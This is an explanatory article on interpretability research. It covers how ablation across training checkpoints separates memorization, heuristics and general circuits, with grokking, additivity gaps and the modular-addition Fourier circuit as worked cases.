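# From Memorized Heuristics to General Circuits: What Ablation Shows Across Training Checkpoints

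## Heuristics, general circuits and the practice of ablating a network during training

A neural network that completes "226 − 68 =" with 158 may do so in several ways. It may have stored that equation during training and reproduce it. It may combine many partial rules. For example, one neuron might respond when the first operand is even, and another might raise the score of every candidate between 150 and 180 when the true result lies in that range. Many other neurons would each contribute a little, and 158 would end up with the highest total. Or the network may run one procedure for subtraction, which also works on pairs of numbers that never appeared in its training data.

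Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied this example in several large language models and found mostly partial rules. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found the single procedure in a much smaller network. They trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, so that sums wrap around at 113 as hours do on a clock face. The network turned each number into a rotation around a circle and added by combining the rotations.

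A network has memorized its training examples when it answers them correctly but does not do the same on unseen ones. A heuristic is a simple rule that gives the right answer on many inputs but fails on other, identifiable ones. A general circuit computes the task correctly on inputs outside the training data. The line between memorization and heuristics is not sharp, because Nikankin and colleagues describe each of their partial rules as a memorized link between a pattern of operands and a set of plausible results.

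Memorization, heuristics and general circuits can all earn the same score on familiar inputs, so researchers vary the test. An in-distribution test uses unseen inputs of the same kind as the training data. Pure memorization fails this test, but heuristics often pass because few of the inputs expose their errors. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs built to differ from the training data, often so that a particular heuristic gives the wrong answer. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a well-known 2019 case in which McCoy and colleagues examined models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did well on the standard test while using syntactic shortcuts that failed under controlled evaluation.

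Still, any such test measures only behaviour. A network with only a general circuit would get the same passing score as one that also retains old memorized answers. To tell them apart, researchers have to interfere with the network itself.

### Components, training steps and checkpoints

Most of the networks studied in this field are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer represents each token (a word, part of a word or a number) as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the sequence to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The MLP consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the output.

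Attention heads and MLPs read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their results back to it. Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that this lets any component influence any later one, even one several layers later. It also makes it practical to delete one contribution and let the rest of the computation proceed.

Researchers choose how finely to divide a network into components. Li and Subramani examined models of roughly two to four billion parameters, which have 234 to 1,188 components if one counts attention heads and whole MLP layers, and 229,376 to 350,208 if one counts MLP neurons. A component can also be a direction in the activations (the numbers the network computes on a given input) or a frequency, as in the clock-like network of Nanda and colleagues.

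A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what each component computes. They start out random, and at each training step an optimizer measures the error on a batch of examples and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

Many training runs also apply weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. In the usual implementation, these settings multiply every weight by 0.999 at each step, in addition to the ordinary update. Without other updates, a weight would shrink to about 37% of its original size after a thousand steps. A mechanism that depends on large weights therefore lasts only as long as updates from the training error keep those weights large.

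### Ablation

A subnetwork is any subset of a network's components, run with the rest switched off. A subnetwork is a circuit if it accounts for a particular behaviour and researchers have assigned roles to its parts. Researchers often use "circuit" more loosely to mean any small set of components with a strong causal effect on a task.

Researchers ablate a component by removing its contribution, then measure how the network's behaviour changes. They remove a circuit to test whether the behaviour needs it, and remove everything else to test whether the circuit is sufficient. In the second test, how closely the circuit matches the full network is called its faithfulness.

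"Removing" a contribution requires putting some value in its place, and three choices are common:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, takes that average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position.
- The remaining method inserts the value that the component had on another input, either a random one (resample ablation) or one that researchers pick to have a different answer (counterfactual ablation).

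Nikankin and colleagues replaced activations in three ways in the same study. To locate the arithmetic circuit, they ran the model on prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activations at a time with those from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". To measure the circuit's faithfulness, they set every component outside the circuit to its mean activation. To test individual heuristics, they set the relevant neurons to zero.

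None of these replacements is neutral. Zero can be a highly unusual value for a component, and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that it may then act as a strong signal to later layers. The mean over many inputs is a better stand-in for missing information, but the network may never produce that value on any of them. A value from another input is realistic, but it carries information about that input into the computation.

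The choice of replacement value can decide a result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits from different bands of inputs. Under resample ablation, circuits had a small advantage on the band they came from, and it was statistically significant in every model. The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. The paper attributes the advantage to the inserted activations, not to real specialization of the circuits. The replacement value is one of six decisions that *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists, along with others such as how finely to divide the network and at which token positions to intervene.

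A fall in accuracy after ablation is hard to interpret without a comparison, since deleting any sizeable part of a network does some damage. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of other components containing the same number of heads and MLPs. For most of their tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the random set. But they also ablated circuits from other tasks, and with one of their two methods for finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. A head or whole MLP can therefore be necessary for arithmetic because it is necessary for nearly everything the network does. Individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks.

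### Grokking

Interest in how mechanisms change during training owes much to an observation in *Grokking* (2022), by Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI. An earlier version was presented at a workshop in 2021. They trained small transformers, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, to fill in tables of mathematical operations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of all the equations as training data. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no access to its digits or size.

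Accuracy on the training equations came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. The loss on the unseen equations (a measure of error that also penalizes confidence in wrong answers) rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall again. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorized its data. Power and colleagues named the delayed rise in test accuracy grokking.

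The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On another task, composing permutations of five objects, networks trained on 25 to 30% of the table took 40 to 50% longer to generalize, at the median, when a further 1% was withheld. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. On some operations, networks did not generalize within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized the training examples, even when given as much as 95% of the table.

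Weight decay was the most effective intervention that Power and colleagues tried on the permutation task. Compared with most of the others, it more than halved the number of examples the network needed. But they left it out of the million-step division run to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Using a different set-up, Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in modular addition without some form of regularization, such as weight decay.

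*Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the training set-up was slightly non-standard and the effect was usually weaker than on tables of operations.

### What a series of checkpoints adds

A pair of accuracy curves shows roughly when something changed, but not what changed. The jump in test accuracy could mark when a general circuit forms, or when a circuit that formed much earlier starts to outweigh the memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues ablated frequencies throughout training and found that the general mechanism had been building up gradually before the jump.

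Ablating a series of checkpoints can show what happened to a mechanism the network depended on earlier in training, as well as what the finished network depends on. If a general circuit replaced a set of heuristics, removing the heuristic components will damage performance badly at an early checkpoint but only slightly at a late one. If training built the general behaviour on top of the heuristics, removing them late will break both the old and new behaviour. If the heuristics remained alongside the general circuit, removing them may matter only for certain inputs, or only once the general circuit is also removed.

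Biderman and colleagues complain that most circuit studies look at a single model, and often at a single checkpoint. As an example of what this can miss, they cite neurons in some networks that respond to just one output class. These neurons once looked like a promising way to understand how a network works, but later research found that they damage performance, and then that they are vestigial, left over from early training.

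Biderman and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, which found that high-level mechanisms stay consistent across checkpoints while the particular neurons involved fluctuate considerably. This makes checkpoints difficult to compare. If a neuron matters at step 10,000 but not at step 100,000, the mechanism may have disappeared or moved to other neurons.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports an experiment that zeroed the same attention heads at step 800, in the middle of grokking, and at step 4,000, the end of training. At the later checkpoint, the intact network scored 84.3% on the in-distribution version of a test task. Zeroing four heads in the first layer cut this to 15.1%, while zeroing four control heads gave 84.7%. Zeroing the four important heads one at a time gave 83.1%, 80.7%, 77.2% and 59.6%, so single ablations alone would have made most of them look minor.

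Before any ablation, the same network scored only 22.1% on the out-of-distribution version of the task. The behaviour's heavy dependence on four heads is convincing evidence that they form a circuit, but it does not show that the circuit is general.

### Coherent procedures or collections of heuristics

Outside small arithmetic tasks, researchers disagree about whether sequence models contain coherent procedures. Much of the argument concerns OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Simple classifiers can read the state of the board from its activations, and editing those activations changes its next move accordingly, which suggests that it has an internal model of the game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on several variants of the game at once and found that the variants share a representation of the board. *Transformers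 Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) makes a similar case for Sudoku.

On the other side, Nikankin and colleagues cite work from 2024 that traced a board-game model's legal moves to many separate heuristics. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes another problem, which Vafa and colleagues found in a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. That version could treat the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it, and it produced mostly invalid games when someone replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. A version trained on random legal games did better in Cao and colleagues' own tests, where the probability of an illegal move stayed low, though it rose to 7.1% by move 58.

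The two camps probably disagree less than they seem to. A network could reconstruct the board accurately from many local rules, and on a 64-square board, enough such rules would work as well as an algorithm.

Research on language is similarly split. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) finds that three simple heuristics (how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how close its meaning is to the context) explain up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that models assign to words. This finding describes the models' outputs and doesn't establish how the models compute them. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) holds that today's language models no longer rely purely on shallow heuristics, but grants that earlier models in many cases relied on heuristics that could mislead them.

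That last claim compares different models. Within a single training run, grokking shows that a network that has memorized its data can later generalize if training continues long enough. Heuristics are a harder case because they already give the network most of the available accuracy, which leaves less error to drive further change. Does late training turn a collection of heuristics into a shared mechanism?

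## How ablation results are measured and compared between checkpoints

Researchers can compare a series of checkpoints using four measures. Each is based on the network's performance on a stated set of inputs, which may be its accuracy or a finer score, such as the probability it gives to the right answer. Below, Pₜ(∅) is the performance of the intact checkpoint from step t, and Pₜ(S) is its performance after researchers ablate the components in the set S.

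### Four measures

The drop is the performance that the checkpoint loses along with S:

Dₜ(S) = Pₜ(∅) − Pₜ(S)

It is negative if S was doing harm, because performance then rises without it.

The opposite experiment keeps S and ablates everything else. If N is the set of all components that the researchers are prepared to ablate, the performance with only S kept is

Kₜ(S) = Pₜ(N ∖ S)

where N ∖ S contains every component in N except those in S.

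The effective size is the number of components in the smallest subnetwork that matches the full network to within a tolerance ε:

Eₜ(ε) = the smallest |S| for which |Pₜ(∅) − Kₜ(S)| ≤ ε

Nobody can compute the exact size of the smallest subnetwork that performs a task in a large network. Even a small language model with 144 attention heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of heads. Researchers instead use a search method that finds some small subnetwork, whose size is only an upper limit on the minimum. If the size found is lower at a later checkpoint, the smallest subnetwork may have shrunk, or the search may have worked better on that checkpoint.

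The additivity gap compares removing two sets, A and B, together with removing them separately:

Gₜ(A, B) = Dₜ(A ∪ B) − Dₜ(A) − Dₜ(B)

With more than two sets, one subtracts the separate drop of each.

A large drop shows that S is necessary, and high performance with only S kept shows that it is sufficient. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews how Jacovi and Goldberg turned similar ideas into criteria for a faithful explanation in 2020. Removing the parts the explanation marks as important should do substantial damage, and removing the parts it marks as unimportant should not. Kadem and Zheng point out that these criteria assume removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. This assumption often fails in transformers, because heads interact through the residual stream and later components can compensate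 for a missing one.

Li and Subramani correct the drop for general damage by using their random control set, C, which matches S in size and make-up:

necessity = (P(C) − P(S)) / P(∅)

Suppose a model scores 80% when intact, 70% without the control set and 30% without the circuit. Removing the circuit lowers the score by 50 points, but removing any set of that size would lower it by about 10, so the necessity is (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5. Dividing by the intact score makes it easier to compare a weak early checkpoint with a strong late one. It doesn't help with a checkpoint that is still guessing, because ablation can hardly lower its score.

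### An example with two components

A hypothetical network has only two components, A and B. It answers 90% of test questions correctly and would score 10% by guessing. The table shows three ways A and B might combine. All the numbers are invented, and the drops are in percentage points.

| How A and B combine | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Additivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
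| Independent contributions | 30 | 40 | 70 | 0 |
| Chain: each needs the other | 80 | 80 | 80 | −80 |
| Mutual backups | 0 | 0 | 80 | +80 |

If components A and B are independent, they handle different questions, so ablating both does as much damage as the two separate ablations added together. If they form a chain, A might find a number in the prompt and B might copy it to the output. Ablating either one leaves the network's accuracy at chance, and ablating the other as well makes no further difference. If they are backups for each other, each computes the whole answer, so the network fails only when both are ablated.

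With two components, keeping only A is the same experiment as removing B. Each half of the chain is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Either backup is sufficient by itself, so neither is necessary. In a study that removed only one component at a time, both backups would look useless. The effective size is 1 for the backups and 2 for the chain. For the independent pair, it is 2 if the subnetwork has to match the full score closely and 1 if the tolerance allows a loss of 30 points.

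Accuracy has a floor and a ceiling, and either can change the sign of the gap. This network reaches the floor when it has lost 80 points, because it is then guessing. Suppose A and B are partial backups. Ablating either one alone lowers accuracy by 50 points, and ablating both would lower it by 110 if accuracy could fall that far. The gap should be +10, but the joint drop stops at 80, so the measured gap is −20, as if A and B formed a chain.

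The ceiling on accuracy has the opposite effect, because an answer counts as right however small its lead. Suppose the right answer to a question scores 5 points higher than the runner-up. Removing either component alone cuts this lead by 4, and removing both cuts it by 6. The gap measured on the lead is 6 − 8 = −2. The gap measured on accuracy is positive, because the answer stays right when one component is removed and becomes wrong when both are.

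These distortions are a particular problem when comparing checkpoints, because accuracy usually starts near the floor and ends near the ceiling. Two components could appear to change from a chain into mutual backups even if the way they work together stays the same. Finer-grained scores help, though the probability of the right answer also has a ceiling.

### One set of heads with gaps of both signs

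Real measurements can be just as hard to interpret. An induction head helps a model continue a repeated passage by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used the weights of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, to sort the heads into communities whose members are well placed to pass information to one another. One community of 30 heads contained the five that behaved most like induction heads. Wang then gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy and measured how much lower its loss was on the copy.

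Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of this benefit, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Ablating only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and ablating only the other 25 removed 72.9%. These separate effects add up to 133.7%, which exceeds the combined effect of 94.7%, so the additivity gap is −39.0 points.

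Wang also split the 25 heads into one that attends to the previous token, whose removal destroyed 1.9%, and the other 24, whose removal destroyed 13.5%. The losses from removing each of the community's three parts now add up to only 76.2%, leaving a gap of +18.5 points.

Both calculations are correct. Among the 25 heads, the previous-token head and the other 24 compensate for each other, since removing them together destroys 72.9% of the benefit and removing them separately destroys a total of 15.4%. The two-way split doesn't show this because it treats the 25 heads as one block. Much of its negative gap also arises because little benefit is left to destroy once copying has stopped, so two parts that destroy 60.8% and 72.9% when removed separately could hardly give a gap above −34. The figure for the 24 heads is also uncertain, because one of its five random control sets destroyed 36.1% of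 the benefit.

The same two-way split of the corresponding community in GPT-2 medium, a larger model, gives a positive gap. The five induction heads accounted for only 4.7%, the rest of the community for 75.4%, and the whole community for 93.4%. An additivity gap therefore depends on the set and how it is divided, so a comparison across training has to use the same division at each checkpoint.

### Random and targeted removal

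Researchers compared ablation results across training well before the work on grokking. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed units from image classifiers in random order and plotted accuracy against the number removed. A unit was a neuron or a feature map (the output of one filter across the whole image). They removed each unit by setting it to zero, after finding that replacing it with its average did more damage.

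Morcos and colleagues forced some networks to memorize by shuffling part of the training labels, because a network can learn shuffled labels only by storing them image by image. They used handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection. Before ablation, all the networks had almost perfect accuracy on their training images. As the researchers ablated more units, the networks trained with shuffled labels lost that accuracy significantly faster than the others, although networks with more shuffled labels did not always lose it faster than those with fewer.

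The pattern also held without shuffling. Among 200 networks with the same architecture, trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that generalized best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalized worst. Morcos and colleagues then followed individual networks during training, summarizing robustness as the area under the ablation curve. In a network learning to classify digits, this area began to shrink when training and test loss started to diverge. In a CIFAR-10 network, the area and the test loss had a correlation of −0.73 over training.

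Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, confirmed that random removal hurts networks that memorize shuffled labels more than networks trained on correct ones. They also used two standard methods to find the directions that best summarize a layer's activity. Subtracting those directions, however, did more damage to the networks trained on correct labels. When they kept only the main directions instead, memorizing networks generally needed more of them in deep layers to preserve their accuracy. In three training runs on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, robustness to this compression peaked almost exactly when test loss was lowest.

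According to Morcos and colleagues, random removal hurts memorizing networks more because storing labels one by one uses more of the network than learning the pattern behind them, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter. This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose two networks have 100 units each, and a general circuit occupies 10 units in one while memorized answers occupy 80 in the other. Removing 10 units at random would remove, on average, one of the 10 and eight of the 80. That is a tenth of the mechanism in both cases, so if the units contributed independently, both networks would lose the same share of their performance.

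The memorizing network must also tolerate less disruption before its answers change. Its correct answers may win by narrower margins, it may have fewer backup copies of its information, or each stored answer may depend on many units at once. Morcos and colleagues found some evidence about backups when they trained networks with dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. Networks trained on shuffled labels withstood ablation up to roughly the fraction of units that dropout had switched off, but beyond that they were much more sensitive than networks trained on correct labels. This could happen if a network kept just enough copies of its information to withstand dropout during training.

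Targeted removal of the 10 units in the general circuit destroys performance on every input, because every input uses them, while removing 10 of the 80 memorizing units leaves many stored answers intact. If a general circuit forms during training, we would therefore expect the network to become more robust to random ablation and more vulnerable to the loss of a few particular components.

Researchers have to identify those components by the effect of removing them, not by what they respond to. In Morcos and colleagues' digit network, how strongly a unit favoured one class barely correlated with the damage from removing it (0.095). In their CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.43. They also tested the networks on images of the same kind as the training data, so greater robustness could reflect good heuristics as easily as a general circuit.

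### What each kind of change predicts

We can use the four measures to predict what different training histories should look like. In the table below, early components are those whose removal does the most damage early in training, and later components are those that become important afterwards. The middle columns describe the end of training.

| Change during training | Removing early components | Keeping only later components | Effective size | Gap between early and later components |
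|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general circuit replaces heuristics or memorization | Costs little | Works | Falls if the new circuit is smaller | Positive while both work, then near zero |
| General behaviour builds on heuristics | Breaks old and new behaviour | Fails | Stays level or grows | Negative |
| Heuristics accumulate | Costs the inputs they handle | Works only on other inputs | Grows | Near zero if the rules cover different inputs |
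| Old mechanisms survive beside a general circuit | Costs little on most inputs | Works | Can be as small as the general circuit | Positive on inputs that both can handle |
| Late training shrinks the network | Depends on which parts remain | Depends on which parts remain | Falls while performance holds steady | Moves towards zero if backups disappear |

Removing the early components doesn't show whether training has dismantled them or they survive alongside the general circuit, because the general circuit makes up for their loss in both cases. Running the early components alone can distinguish the two, since they should still answer their old inputs if they have survived and fail if they have been dismantled. Testing on out-of-distribution inputs can also help. If an old heuristic still pushes the network towards wrong answers on those inputs, removing it will raise accuracy, so the measured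 drop will be negative.

To show that general behaviour builds on heuristics, researchers need both in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. If it does, ablating the early components should hurt performance even on inputs where the heuristic alone gives the wrong answer. To test whether general behaviour is an accumulation of narrow rules, researchers need to break the results down by type of input, because an average over a mixed test can make many such rules look like one moderately important mechanism.

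A change can also combine several rows. For example, a general circuit might replace some heuristics and build on others, and late training might then shrink whatever is left. The predictions are therefore most useful when applied to particular sets of components and inputs rather than to a whole training run.

### Fixed components or a new search at each checkpoint

Before comparing checkpoints, researchers have to decide which components to ablate. One option is to find the circuit in the final checkpoint and ablate the same components at every earlier one. Nanda and colleagues did this with the frequencies a model uses for modular addition, measuring excluded loss and restricted loss. Because the set stays the same, the performance drop from ablating it can be plotted as a single curve over training.

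A search of the final checkpoint finds only the components that matter at the end of training. Ablating those components at earlier checkpoints shows how the final mechanism developed but misses any mechanism that disappeared. If the model relied on a group of heuristic neurons at step 5,000 but they had lost all influence by step 50,000, the search would not select them. Ablating components chosen at an early checkpoint can track the heuristics as they decline but can't identify what replaced them. Testing whether one mechanism replaced another therefore requires both sets of components.

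Ablating the same set of components at every checkpoint also assumes that each component keeps its role. Tigges and colleagues' results suggest that a stable mechanism can move between neurons. If it does, the drop in performance from removing a fixed set will change even though the mechanism itself has not.

The other option is to search again at each checkpoint. This can catch heuristics that later vanish, but researchers then have to judge whether the sets of components found at two checkpoints are the same mechanism. They often measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components in both sets by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

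The overlap between checkpoints' circuits is hard to interpret. In finished models, the circuits of heads and MLPs that Li and Subramani found with two search methods overlapped by only 0.23 on average for the same model and task. With one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. An overlap of 0.5 between checkpoints might therefore mean that the mechanism lasted, or only that the search tends to select certain components for every task. Backup components add to the uncertainty, because several subnetworks may work equally well and the search may select a different one each time.

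Two comparisons would make the overlap more informative. Researchers can repeat the search on one checkpoint with different examples to learn how much the result varies when the network has not changed. They can also ablate the set from step 5,000 at step 50,000, and the set from step 50,000 at step 5,000. If ablating each set greatly reduces performance at both checkpoints, that is better evidence of continuity than overlap alone.

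Li and Subramani tracked circuits through ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open language model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint they found a separate circuit for every example, then picked out the components that appeared in at least 95% of these circuits. In the first 32 billion tokens, these common components made up 44 to 67% of the average example's circuit, depending on the task. The share fell to between 0 and 26% for the rest of the main training stage.

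For most of that stage, the model was close to guessing on four of the six tasks, so its early circuits can't have shared a mechanism for solving them that later broke up into separate heuristics. Accuracy on addition, for example, was about 2% before the final stage of training on curated data and 37% after it.

The clearest results came from indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, the larger circuits that Li and Subramani tested for this task had a necessity of 50 to 70%. After the final stage, their necessity was only 9 to 13%. The model might have formed backups, or the circuits might have come to vary more between examples, so that the common components no longer captured what each example used. The second explanation has some support, because agreement between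 examples fell on this task in the final stage.

### Components that many tasks share

If late training merged separate heuristics into a shared mechanism, components that once served a single kind of input should come to serve several, and removing them should damage several tasks at once. Such damage would not prove a merger, however, because some components may be useful for almost anything the network does.

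Li and Subramani swapped circuits between tasks in five finished models. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about copying colours, and two sets of science questions. They use "specificity gap" to mean the extra damage from removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's. The gap averaged at most 5.4 percentage points for heads and MLPs. For individual neurons, it was 29.4 or 26.8 points, depending on the search method.

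The neuron circuits were specific to a task but varied across its examples. Components that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of only 3.9% of each example's neuron circuit with one method and 4.5% with the other. The corresponding figures for circuits of heads and MLPs, which were not task-specific, were 88.6% and 78.4%. A study of checkpoints could therefore find more or less sharing simply because it divided the network differently.

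In one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were whole MLPs, and the other three were attention heads. One head directed about 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. The other two attended more to whichever parts of the prompt mattered for the task. One of these two gave 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in indirect object identification. Looking up the relevant tokens is useful in both tasks, but sharing a head that does this doesn't mean that the model solves them with the same algorithm.

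Li and Subramani also allow for a more favourable reading, that reusable operations of this kind help models to generalize. Ablation results would still have to distinguish a merger from a general utility. In a merger, the components should begin as specific to separate tasks, and removing them later in training should damage the tasks that could share a procedure while leaving unrelated tasks mostly unaffected. For instance, the same ablation would come to impair both addition and subtraction, but not copying a colour.

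## Modular addition: a Fourier circuit takes over from memorized answers

The best-documented case of a general circuit replacing memorization comes from a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, or about 3,830 pairs, and the rest served as the test set. It read each pair as three tokens, "a b =", and at the last token it produced a logit, or score, for each possible answer c from 0 to 112.

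The network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it for 40,000 epochs with a weight decay of 1. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, was a single training step because every update used all the training questions. The network soon answered every training question correctly, but its test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

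### Adding by rotation

The network represents the number a as an angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are about 3.2 degrees apart, so the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once. At frequency 14, they are 44.6 degrees apart and go round 14 times. There are 56 distinct frequencies, because frequency 113 − k traces the same circle as frequency k in the opposite direction.

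The finished network relied on five of them, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. For each one it carried out the same steps:

1. The embedding, which converts tokens into vectors, supplies the cosine and sine of wₖa and wₖb.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle: cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb), and sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
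3. The output weights hold cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) for every candidate answer c, and use them to compute cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b))sin(wₖc).
4. The network adds up the results, giving each frequency a weight αₖ, so that logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖcos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

Step 2 is the difficult one because it requires multiplying inputs, and most operations in a network only add weighted inputs. Attention can multiply because a head scales what it reads from a and b by proportions that depend on the question. In this network, those proportions followed a wave of a single frequency. Two of the heads multiplied these proportions by values that were also waves of that frequency, which produced the required products. The other two heads mainly amplified the key frequencies. In the MLP, 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a formula built from one key frequency, and replacing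 their activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%.

The cosine in step 4 equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. One frequency would therefore be enough to rank the right answer first, but only by a small margin. At frequency 14, eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost a complete turn, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding several frequencies together widens the gap between the right answer and most of these close wrong answers.

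The table shows the sum if all five frequencies have a weight of 1.

| Answer off by | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right answer) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 16 and scores 2.41 below the correct answer. An answer that is off by 1 scores far lower, because being numerically close to the correct answer gives no advantage on these circles.

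The real network's five weights were not all equal. When Nanda and colleagues fitted them to the network's logits, the formula accounted for 95% of the logits' variance. Replacing the logits with the formula's output reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

### Ablating the finished network

A formula can fit a network's output without describing what the network depends on, so Nanda and colleagues also ablated frequencies. They computed the logits for all 12,769 questions, split them into waves in a and b, and set chosen waves to zero. Computing every logit is possible only because the task has so few questions. Removing any one of the key frequencies raised the loss significantly, but removing any other single frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸.

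That 70% improvement is tiny in absolute terms, because the intact network already gave the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%. It matters because it shows that the five frequencies are sufficient. In the equal-weight example, removing frequency 52 would cut the right answer's lead from 2.41 to 0.76, which would affect the loss but not the accuracy.

In a second test, Nanda and colleagues ablated parts of the MLP's activity. The output weights read from the MLP along ten main directions, a cosine and a sine direction for each key frequency. Keeping only the activity along those directions halved the loss. Removing that activity and keeping the rest raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

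The embedding had sizeable weights at six frequencies, but the later parts of the network made significant use of only five. Anyone who identified the circuit from the embedding alone would have included a frequency the network did not need.

Four more runs with different random starting weights produced the same algorithm, each with its own set of three or four key frequencies. Removing those frequencies left the networks with losses between 6.5 and 11, while keeping only those frequencies reduced their losses by more than 70%.

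### Excluded loss, restricted loss and three phases of training

To find out when the network began to depend on this circuit, Nanda and colleagues repeated the output ablations throughout training, using the key frequencies of the finished network each time. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions after removing the key frequencies from the logits. If it is high, the network needs the circuit. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the key frequencies and a constant term, and a low value means that the circuit is sufficient.

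Excluded loss can distinguish the circuit from memorized answers because memorized answers need not follow a few regular waves. They should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five of the 56 should leave most of their contribution intact. A network that has only memorized will therefore have a low excluded loss. The measure uses training questions because memorized answers don't help with any others.

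Nanda and colleagues divided the run into three phases, followed by a stable period.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Begins to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

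During memorization, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was learning the training answers without the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the training and test losses hardly changed, but the excluded loss rose, which showed that the network increasingly depended on the circuit.

The training loss stayed flat because the circuit and the memorized answers both raise the right answer's score on training questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorization alone puts the right answer 10 points ahead. Later, memorization contributes 6 points and the circuit contributes 4. The lead is still 10 points, so the training loss is the same, but removing the circuit would now cut the lead by 4 points.

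The weights that store memorized answers still affect the logits on unseen questions. They don't encode the answers to those questions, so their effect is noise, which may favour a wrong answer. If the noise puts a wrong answer 6 points ahead of the right one and the circuit closes only 4 points of that gap, the network still gets the question wrong. Restricted loss is calculated with most of the noise removed, so it begins to fall while the test loss is still flat. The network starts to generalize when the circuit is strong enough, and the noise weak enough, for the right answer to have the highest logit.

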